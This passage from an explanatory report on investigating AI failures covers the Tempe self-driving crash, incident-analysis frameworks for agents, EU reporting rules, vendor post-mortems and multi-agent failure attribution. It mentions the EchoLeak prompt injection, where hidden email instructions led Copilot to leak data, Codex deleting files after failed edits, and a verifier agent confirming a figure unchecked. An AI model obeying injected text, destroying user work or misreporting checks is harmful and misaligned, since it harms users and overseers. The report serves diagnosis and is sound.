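For this reason STPA also covers accidents in which no component broke. Suppose a customer returns two pairs of headphones, at €80 each, long after the deadline. The chatbot makes one payment per item and neither exceeds €100, so the staff never see the €160 refund. The payment tool and the approval rule both did what their programmers specified. A list of broken parts would not contain this case, but an analyst who asked what the staff are told about refunds would probably find it. STPA doesn't replace the fault tree, because it gives no probabilities and produces a very long list of unsafe actions for a large system.

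### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the fullest account.

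The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. From then on the software classified her as one thing after another, but never as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
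| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions, called its tracking history. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored that history and treated the woman as a new object. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. She was crossing the road the whole time, but except for a moment when it planned to steer around her, the software did not predict that she would be in the car's way until 1.2 seconds before the crash.

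Even then the car did not brake hard. A rule called action suppression held braking back for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added the rule because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. No alert sounded when that second began. When the second ended, the software still couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits, and another rule prevented hard braking that would only lessen an impact. With 0.2 seconds left before impact, the software sounded an alert and began a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

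The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving the car. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its system on 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. This simulation is a substitution test, but it favors Volvo's system because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

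The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start to respond.

Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier. Supervisors rarely reviewed the cabin video, and the group had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The group also knew that people crossed outside crosswalks, because it trained operators for this.

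The driving system reported no sensor or system failure, and investigators found no contributing mechanical defect. In STPA's terms, the braking command was missing and the alert came too late. The software depended on the operator to handle emergencies, but she had left the driving to it, and it did not alert her during the first full second of the emergency.

### The classifier and the rules around it

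The NTSB's description of the system does not identify which components were learned. The classifier almost certainly was, because nobody can specify by hand what a pedestrian looks like in laser data. The rest seems to be mostly hand-written rules. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, describes several of these rules. For example, the software did not treat an unknown object as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

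The main report blurs the distinction in one place, where it attributes the misclassification to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers. Elsewhere, it places this omission in a later step, when the software assigned a goal to an object it had already classified. The software could assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but it assigned no goal to one farther away. It might still have predicted her crossing from her speed and direction, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

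Engineers could therefore have repaired either the classifier, by making its output steadier, or the rule, by keeping the tracking history. Changing the rule looks like the better choice, because a learned classifier will always make some mistakes, and under this rule each change of class erased the evidence that the pedestrian was moving. Keeping the history also protects against mistakes that nobody has seen yet. Uber did change the rule, and also added crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians.

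The braking rules are harder to judge one at a time, because each limited the effect of removing the others. Removing only the one-second delay would have changed almost nothing, since the software still would not have braked hard for a collision it couldn't prevent. Removing both the delay and that restriction would have helped only a little, because a third rule limited how quickly braking could increase. With that limit set at 5 m/s³, the software needed about 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking of 7 m/s².

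At the recorded speeds, the car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had started braking at the beginning of that time, within both limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted afterwards, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

Uber eventually changed all three rules. In its simulation, software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and avoided the crash. But that software included both the new prediction and braking rules, along with any improvement to the classifier, so the simulation can't show how much each change contributed.

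### Causes and records for agents

The NTSB could reconstruct those seconds because Uber supplied the recorded data and a playback from the sensors. Public databases of AI incidents contain nothing comparable because they rely on news articles and voluntary reports, which rarely include a system's prompts or logs.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework for investigating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a browser or a bank account. They sort causes into three groups:

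- System factors stay the same across uses. They include the training and feedback data, the learning method, the system prompt and the harness, which is the software around the model that builds its prompts and runs its tools.
- Contextual factors belong to the occasion, such as an ambiguous request, a tool that is unavailable or a web page with false information.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

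The last group describes observable behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues don't claim that agents think as people do.

They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data. The system factor was a harness that caught neither the instructions nor the leak, and the contextual factor was the email. The cognitive error may have been failing to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or distinguishing them and complying anyway.

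Those two errors probably need different repairs, and we can't tell from the public record which one occurred. Calling a failure a cognitive error identifies the operation that went wrong, such as telling commands apart, but not the component responsible. The label is most useful for choosing which records to check next.

Ezell and colleagues list the records an investigator needs:

- Activity logs should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, as well as the model's written reasoning, although that reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.
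- System documentation should give the exact version, recent changes, the temperature and the random seed, so that someone can rerun the incident. Serious cases may also require access to the model itself.
- Tool records should include permissions, errors and the tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

Many of these records do not last long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its policies. Under agreements with some approved business customers, it stored nothing by default. The researchers recommend a default period that developers can extend, with longer storage where an agent handles money or other sensitive tasks.

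### What EU rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in final form in July 2025, calls for a root-cause analysis after a serious incident. Companies can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The provision is in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The chapter's chairs assumed that there would be 5 to 15 such providers.

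The analysis must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Companies can leave it out of the initial report, which is due 2 to 15 days after they learn of their model's involvement, depending on the harm, but must include it in the final report, which is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. They must keep the information they gather for at least five years, but this won't help if the logs expired before anyone collected them.

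The measure prescribes no method and lets the company decide how deep the analysis goes, provided the detail suits the severity of the incident. On 4 November 2025, the Commission also published a reporting template whose fields follow the Code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

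The Code draws its boundary around the model. Providers must document how their model fits into larger systems and how the software components feed into one another, but only as far as they know. A shop's retriever could easily fall outside that documentation.

Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to investigate serious incidents, and to inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who swaps components in the live system without first informing them could break this rule. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, July 2026).

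### Where to stop

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency, followed by the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. One could argue for putting Uber's failures first. The NTSB concluded in the same report that people are very poor at watching for failures in automation, so Uber could have foreseen that an operator would get distracted.

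Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued that a chain of causes has no natural beginning. Investigators stop tracing it back when they reach an event that seems a familiar explanation or one they know how to fix. The physician Richard Cook went further in *How Complex Systems Fail* and rejected the idea of a root cause. He argued that serious accidents need several contributing faults, none sufficient alone, and that singling one out serves a social need to assign blame.

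A root cause is rarely the first cause or the only one. At Tempe, an attentive operator, Volvo's brakes or a different tracking rule would each probably have saved the woman's life. Some stopping points are still better than others, though, and investigators can explain why they stopped where they did. A usable rule is to follow each branch back to a condition that a named person or organisation can change. The change should prevent this failure and others like it, even if a different person is on duty or a learned component makes a new mistake. Investigators should then look one step further back, and stop only if that step suggests no further repair. If the records run out first, they should mark the branch as unexplained.

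Dismissing the operator fails this test. In the year before the crash, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine, but this operator was still watching television. The branch leads to two things Uber could change: the use of a single operator and the unwatched cabin video. Uber went back to two operators and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

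One step further back, the head of operations was doubling as safety manager. Someone with no other job might also have questioned the disabled brakes, so another repair was to create a separate safety department, which Uber did. A step beyond that, Arizona did not review applications for such tests. Uber's engineers could reasonably have stopped tracing causes there, but the NTSB could make recommendations to the state and did so.

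The tracking rule meets the test on the classification branch. There may well have been another repair to make one step further back, in the classifier's training, but the NTSB's account of the system doesn't describe how Uber trained the classifier, so that part of the branch remains unexplained.

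## Finding the fault in the serving pipeline

The serving pipeline is the software and hardware that carry a customer's message to the model and bring back a reply. Engineers can often find a fault there by rerunning a request and changing one component at a time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed accounts of two such investigations, from September 2025 and April 2026. In both cases, users noticed the failures weeks before the company could explain them.

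### From a complaint to a cause

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter for the engineers who run the company's services, advises them to stop the damage and save the logs before looking for the cause. For the shop's chatbot, this means rolling back to February's version. The engineers can then look for the fault on a copy of the system.

They begin by reproducing the failure. Suppose they rerun 100 stored questions from customers who wrote casually, and the chatbot gets 36 wrong, the same rate as in live use. (The shop's figures are again invented.) They then run substitution tests, replaying the same questions with one component at a time put back to its February version:

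| Component put back | Wrong answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| Language model | 34 |
| System prompt | 37 |
| Retriever | 3 |

A difference of one or two answers could be luck, but a drop from 36 to 3 is too large for that, so the fault probably lies in the retriever.

The team has changed the retriever 16 times since February. To find the change responsible for the fault, the engineers sort the changes by date and test a version that contains only the first eight. If that version fails, one of those eight changes introduced the fault. Otherwise, one of the later eight did. Each test halves the list, so four tests are enough. This method is called *bisection*, and even a million changes would take only 20 tests.

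Bisection assumes that a single change causes the failure. If the failure needs one change from each half, neither half produces it alone, and the engineers must search each half with the other applied. *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) presents delta debugging, a method that automates the search for the smallest set of changes that produces a failure. Zeller's prototype found one harmful change among 178,000 changed lines of the GDB debugger within a few hours.

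The change that bisection finds may have several parts, and engineers can use ablation to find which of them matter. If the change altered eight of the retriever's settings, they can restore them one at a time. Delta debugging can also find the parts that matter. According to Saarland University, researchers have used it to isolate the input that makes a program fail, such as a web page that breaks a browser. Engineers could cut down a long prompt in the same way if they have an automatic test that detects the failure.

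The last step is to put the suspected fault back. Swapping in the old retriever also meant restarting the server, and the restart may have loaded a fresh copy of the index, which could have fixed the failure by itself. If the engineers restart the server again with the faulty setting and the errors return, they can rule out that explanation. Google considers reproducing a problem at will definitive proof of its cause, but says this is often difficult in a live system. It also warns that a test can change what it measures. For example, detailed logging may make a slow server even slower while engineers are investigating the slowness.

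### When removing a fault changes nothing

An engineer can run a substitution test by replacing a component and checking whether the failure disappears. If it does, the failure would not have happened but for that part. Lawyers use the same *but-for test* to ask whether a harm would have happened without the defendant's act. The test gives the wrong answer when two parts each have a fault that is enough to cause the failure, because replacing either part leaves the other fault in place.

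Suppose last year's page is still in the index, and someone has also left the line "Returns: 60 days" in the system prompt. Either is enough to make the chatbot answer 60:

| | Line in the prompt | Line deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's page | 60 days | 60 days |
| Current page | 60 days | 30 days |

If an engineer replaces only the page, the system still answers 60, and the same happens if the engineer deletes only the line. By the but-for test, then, neither caused the failure. Reintroduction works better, because once the engineer has repaired both, putting either one back brings back the wrong answer. The page also correctly counts as a cause under Woodward's definition, which lets the engineer hold the other variables at any value. With the line deleted, replacing the page changes the answer.

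*Masking* is a different problem, in which one part hides or compensates for a fault in another. Suppose the retriever returns last year's page, but a filter changes "60 days" to "30 days" in every reply. Customers see the same answer whether or not the retriever is repaired. The failure appears when someone deletes the filter, perhaps because it looks like a clumsy leftover. By the but-for test, the deletion is the cause, since customers would otherwise have received the right answer. But restoring the filter leaves the retriever broken. Trained networks can compensate for damaged parts in a similar way, which makes ablations inside them hard to interpret.

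Engineers can catch both problems by changing two components together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 13 components in the shop's drawing form 78 pairs, and there are 8,192 ways to combine old and new versions of all of them. Engineers usually test the pairs they have reason to suspect, so it helps if whoever adds a workaround also writes down why.

### Three faults in August 2025

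In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the complaints to three faults, all of them outside the model's weights:

| Fault | Began | Models | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router sent requests to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Repair from 4 September |
| Servers produced corrupted tokens | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Rollback on 2 September |
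| Compiler broke the selection of likely tokens | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, perhaps Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Rollbacks from 4 September |

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells it both directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Each fault affected a different mix of models and platforms, so the complaints contradicted one another and did not point to a single cause.

The routing error started with servers that Anthropic was preparing for a larger *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once. From 5 August, the router sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to these servers by mistake. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Routing was "sticky", so a user who had reached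 the wrong server once would probably stay on it. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Anthropic located the fault but does not explain why short requests did worse on those servers.

The token corruption came from a misconfiguration on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

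Different faults can produce the same symptom, even an unusual one. In autumn 2025, users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, saw answers switch languages in mid-sentence. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) traced this to a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose.

### The workaround that hid a fault

The compiler fault was a case of masking. Anthropic's sampling code discards all but the most probable tokens before it draws one, typically keeping enough to make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. Sorting the probabilities across many chips is slow, so the code used a shortcut called *approximate top-k*, which finds the k most probable tokens but may miss some of the less likely of these.

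Chern, Hechtman and colleagues (2022), in *TPU-KNN*, describe how the shortcut works. It divides the candidates into L bins and keeps only the best one in each. If two of the top k fall into the same bin, the shortcut loses the lower one. On average, the share that survives is at least

((L − 1)/L)^(k − 1)

For 50 tokens and 1,000 bins, this is about 95%. The shortcut always keeps the most probable token, because no other token in its bin can have a higher probability. If the shortcut drops that token, something has malfunctioned.

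In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. They added a workaround, and in August 2025 they traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler ran some operations in a more precise 32-bit format to save time.

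Such a mismatch can make a token disappear. In a simplified example, one operation calculates the highest probability as 0.4010, which the 16-bit format stores as about 0.4004. Another operation searches the rounded numbers for a token with a probability of at least 0.4010 and finds none.

On 26 August, the engineers released new sampling code that removed the mismatch. They also deleted the workaround, because they believed they had repaired the fault that had made it necessary. Deleting it exposed a second fault, which made approximate top-k return completely wrong results for certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together).

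The fault was hard to isolate because it came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Eventually they isolated the fault in a short piece of code that gave wrong results on a TPU and correct ones on an ordinary processor. This was a substitution test in which the code stayed the same while the compiler and chip changed.

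The release of 26 August only exposed an older fault. Bisection would have led to that release, and it would also have passed the but-for test, since the failure began with it and stopped after a rollback. If the engineers had stopped at the rollback, they would have kept a workaround without knowing everything it did, and the next person to remove it would have caused the same failure. Instead, they switched to an exact version of top-k, which by then was only slightly slower, and worked with the compiler's developers on the fault.

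The evidence for the compiler fault is stronger for some models than for others. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and had user reports consistent with it on Opus 3. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 and rolled that model back as a precaution, so nobody knows whether the compiler contributed to the complaints about Sonnet 4. The other two faults may be enough to explain those complaints.

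The diagnosis also changed during the investigation, and finding one fault did not explain all the complaints. On 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's series of public notices about the incident, listed two faults as resolved. On 12 September, it added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second fault. Anthropic described a third fault only in its post-mortem of 17 September.

### Why overall scores missed the faults

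Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline users were reporting. Anthropic says this is partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Another likely reason is that a fault affecting few requests hardly changes an average score.

Anthropic has not published failure rates, so the rates here are invented. Suppose 5% of requests fail on the right servers and 25% fail on the wrong ones. If the router sends 0.8% of requests astray, the overall failure rate is

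0.992 × 5% + 0.008 × 25% = 5.16%

If it sends 16% astray, the rate is 8.2%. To tell two failure rates p₁ and p₂ apart, a team needs roughly this many requests from each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Comparison | Failure rates | Requests needed from each group |
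|---|---|---|
| Before the fault and after, 0.8% misrouted | 5% and 5.16% | About 295,000 |
| Before the fault and after, 16% misrouted | 5% and 8.2% | About 940 |
| Right servers and wrong servers | 5% and 25% | About 50 |

The first number is so large because the formula divides by the square of the difference. When a fault affects a twentieth as many requests, the team needs about 300 times as many requests to detect it.

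In the last row, an engineer who records which component handled each request can detect the difference with about 100 requests instead of nearly 600,000. Sticky routing gave some users a similar advantage, because a whole session on a bad server is much easier to notice than one bad answer among a hundred. This may be why users detected the problem first.

A larger sample doesn't help if the test requests never pass through the faulty part. Anthropic said it would start running evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like the routing error, which suggests that its earlier test requests often took a different path from customers' requests. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when users had not reported them.

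A narrow test can detect a fault that an overall score misses. After the token corruption, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. Thai characters almost never belong in an answer to an English question, so even a few suggest a fault. If a fault puts them in one answer in a thousand, a sample of 3,000 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one such answer.

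### Claude Code in spring 2026

The April 2026 investigation concerned Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again describes three causes, which affected different users at different times. Anthropic says it could immediately rule out the servers that run its models and the API through which other companies' software uses them. This in effect bisected the system itself, because the fault then had to be in the software between the user and the API.

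The earliest cause was Anthropic's decision on 4 March to lower Claude Code's default effort, which controls how long the model reasons before it acts, from high to medium. Users had complained that the program seemed to freeze, and in Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits. The setting worked as intended, but many users would rather have waited for better results. They could have run a substitution test by changing the setting back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the option easier to find. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

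The next was a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new request, so that the model has the reasons for its previous edits. It also uses a cache, which stores text the servers have already processed and makes repeated requests cheaper. The cache expires after a long break. On 26 March, Anthropic released code that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, because the servers would have to process the whole conversation again anyway.

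The code should have cleared the old reasoning once after a long break, but it cleared reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Suppose a programmer takes a long lunch after turn 20 and then continues to turn 30. The intended version would have sent the model its reasoning from all the turns since lunch, but the faulty one kept only the most recent block. The model still had a record of its edits but not most of the reasons for them, and it became forgetful and repetitive.

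Clearing the reasoning also changed the text of each request, so the requests no longer matched the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected. The diagnosis is more credible because one mechanism explains two unrelated complaints.

For about two weeks, the lower effort level and the history bug were both active. A user with an interrupted session could have had poor results from either, and restoring the effort level on 7 April would not have fixed the history bug. An engineer who judged that change only by whether the user stopped complaining would have wrongly concluded that effort made no difference.

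### The experiments that hid the history bug

Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which few tests would include. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran on Anthropic's servers, only for employees, and affected how messages queued. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore missed the bug even when they tested the public version of Claude Code. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

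The masking affected the investigation because engineers were trying to reproduce the failure on a different system from the one that had failed. To avoid this problem in OpenAI's Codex investigation, Tibo and the Codex team moved all employees to the setup that customers used and removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn optional or experimental code on and off. Sixty switches allow more than 10¹⁸ combinations, so removing the switches is far more practical than testing every combination.

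### A 3% drop from one instruction

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt because its new model, Opus 4.7, wrote too much. The instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and measured the effect with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic deleted the instruction on 20 April.

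Bisection would have been a poor way to find this fault. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* lists nine releases between the repair of 10 April and the version that removed the instruction. Four tests can find the first bad release among nine if every test is reliable. But in a hypothetical case where the share of completed tasks fell from 80% to 77%, each test would need about 2,900 tasks per version and would still miss the drop one time in five. A search that had to detect the drop three times would then succeed only about half the time.

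Ablating many lines on several evaluations can make some appear to matter by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared in two models, although similar models may well share the same quirks. Anthropic also says that the instruction did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so part of the 3% drop may be an interaction effect, which appears only when two things change together.

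### How far outsiders can check these accounts

Anthropic wrote both post-mortems and has an interest in how people explain its failures. In each, it denied ever lowering quality on purpose. Outsiders cannot test this denial because they do not have access to its logs or servers.

Some outside evidence fits the second account. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had started editing code before studying it, and that it reasoned less deeply. Lower effort and lost history could each produce this pattern, so her data is not enough to distinguish them. Another user claimed that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic announced their removal, and wrote a script to counteract them. InfoQ treats the script's success as support for Anthropic's diagnosis,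 but the support is weak because the script countered five suspected problems at once.

A later episode gives users a reason to be careful with such denials. *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with hidden limits on some requests about language-model research, to stop people from using Claude to develop other AI models. The company withdrew the limits two days later and admitted that hiding them had been wrong. The episode shows that a company may deliberately change a model's answers without telling users, though it does not contradict the technical findings in the post-mortems.

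Outsiders can at least detect that something has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months. They recorded the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens of each reply and compared the averages of consecutive 24-hour periods. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. In tests on modified models, the method could detect a single step of further training, and it costs about $0.14 a year per service. The researchers asked four providers about suspected changes; two did not answer and two said they could not share details.

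The method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software. It also works only with services that reveal their probabilities, and only 23% of those the researchers reached through one large gateway did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by using only the answers. Neither approach is well suited to the faults Anthropic had. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a day's 24 samples would include a misrouted one only about one day in six. Isolated prompts also would not reveal a fault that loses history, because they have none.

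### Parts with a specification

Anthropic could explain most of these failures because people had written the faulty parts to do specific jobs. Engineers could compare what the router, approximate top-k and the history-clearing code did with what each was meant to do. They could also replace each part without changing the model's weights, and test some parts separately. To test approximate top-k, for example, an engineer can give it a list of numbers and check whether it keeps the largest ones.

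The length limit was only partly like this. A person wrote it and could delete it, but its effect depended on how a trained model responded to the words. Ablation measured the drop but didn't explain it, and Anthropic offers no mechanism. The model may do some of its reasoning in the text between tool calls, so a 25-word limit could cut that reasoning short. Without a known mechanism, engineers have to measure the effect again for every new model.

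The Codex investigation found several problems but no single badly broken part. Tibo and the Codex team compared types of hardware, versions of the program, prompts, and the exact tokens that reached the model. Some older hardware did slightly worse, and accuracy fell when the program repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space. The bug behind the language switching affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some requests also contained two extra newline characters, which the team concluded were harmless.

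The engineers found no large fault that could explain a steady decline, and attributed the complaints to small problems and changes in behaviour over time. One problem came from the model's choices. When an edit to a file failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which could lose the user's work if something interrupted it halfway. The engineers could restrict risky sequences of edits immediately, but they left the full fix to the training of future models.

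## Finding the step at which an agent's run went wrong

An agent can fail even when the pipeline that serves it works correctly, because it makes a series of choices and each one depends on what came before. For example, when Codex deleted a file it had failed to edit, nothing in the serving software was broken. Investigators explain this kind of failure by reading the record of the run to find the step at which it went wrong, a task researchers call *failure attribution*. Most of the research is on multi-agent systems, in which several agents, often the same model with different instructions, pass messages to one another.

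A *trace* is the record of a run. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected unusually complete traces in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. For each step, these show which agent acted, everything it received (its instructions, earlier messages and any text the harness added), what it wrote, and each tool call with its input and result. The traces also include each agent's standing prompt and the system's code.

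Suppose the shop now uses four agents to answer questions about returns. The customer asks whether she can still return the headphones she bought 40 days ago, and the run goes like this:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Asks the researcher for the return limit |
| 2 | Researcher | Opens the current policy page, which gives 30 days, and reports 60 days |
| 3 | Orchestrator | Asks the verifier to check the figure against the page |
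| 4 | Verifier | Confirms the figure without opening the page |
| 5 | Orchestrator | Asks the writer to answer the customer |
| 6 | Writer | Tells her that she has 60 days |

The failure becomes visible at step 6, but the writer only passed on what it had received.

### Two rules for the same run

Many later studies use the definition that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake at step t, replace it with a correct action, keep all the earlier steps, and let the later ones follow from the correction. Call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The mistake is *decisive* if the original run failed and the new one succeeds. If several mistakes are decisive, the rule picks the earliest:

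t* = min{t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0}

The agent that acted at t* is the responsible agent. This is the but-for test, applied to a single step.

In the example, correcting either step 2 or step 4 gives the customer the right answer. If the researcher reports 30 days, the verifier confirms a true figure. If the verifier opens the page, it finds the error. Step 2 comes first, so under this rule the researcher is at fault.

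Chen and colleagues instead look for the step at which failure became inevitable:

t* = min{t : every feasible continuation after step t fails}

They illustrate the rule with a case much like this one and blame the verifier. The run could still have succeeded after step 2, because the verifier was supposed to catch false figures, but it could not after step 4.

Taken literally, the formula doesn't pick step 4, because the writer could still have opened the policy page before answering. It picks step 4 only if "feasible" continuations exclude those in which one agent does another's job. The earliest-error rule also requires someone to decide beforehand that step 1 was not a mistake, since the orchestrator could have prevented the failure there by stating the right limit itself. Both rules therefore depend on a description of what each agent was supposed to do. The shop can write one for a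 verifier fairly easily, but it is harder to say how much an orchestrator should check for itself.

The choice of rule affects which agent gets repaired. If the researcher is wrong in 10% of runs and the verifier misses half of those errors, 5% of customers get a wrong limit. Halving either rate lowers this to 2.5%, so the failure rate alone doesn't favor either repair. A better verifier would also catch errors by other agents, which seems a good reason to start there, whichever rule one uses.

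Some runs contain two unrelated mistakes that each spoil part of the answer, so correcting one is not enough. For these runs, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the mistake whose correction reduces the failure most.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, the first large test of whether language models can find the decisive step. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, which were trying to answer questions that required web searches, files and other tools. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, each for a single question, and their runs last at most ten steps. The other runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and some exceed 100 steps.

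Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They needed 84 hours in total, were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and settled those by discussion. Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o do the same task in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log that contained the mistake.

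| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |

These figures average the results for both kinds of system, with and without the right answer to the original question. The best method for finding the step was barely better than guessing. A model that reads the whole log can compare the agents but tends to miss the exact step. A model that reads one step at a time has to decide before it reads whether a later agent corrected the error. On runs of more than about 90 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

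The results were more useful in aggregate. All three methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that made the most decisive errors. A hundred diagnoses taken together could therefore help a team decide which agent to improve, even though each one is unreliable.

### Better results in 2026

Better methods and better models have since raised accuracy on Who&When a great deal. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, still used GPT-4o but first had it identify which earlier steps each step took information from. Their method traces the wrong answer back along these links and separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps. The model then predicts which correction would have prevented the failure, but the method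 does not rerun anything to test the prediction.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The last row gives the best of the five in each column:

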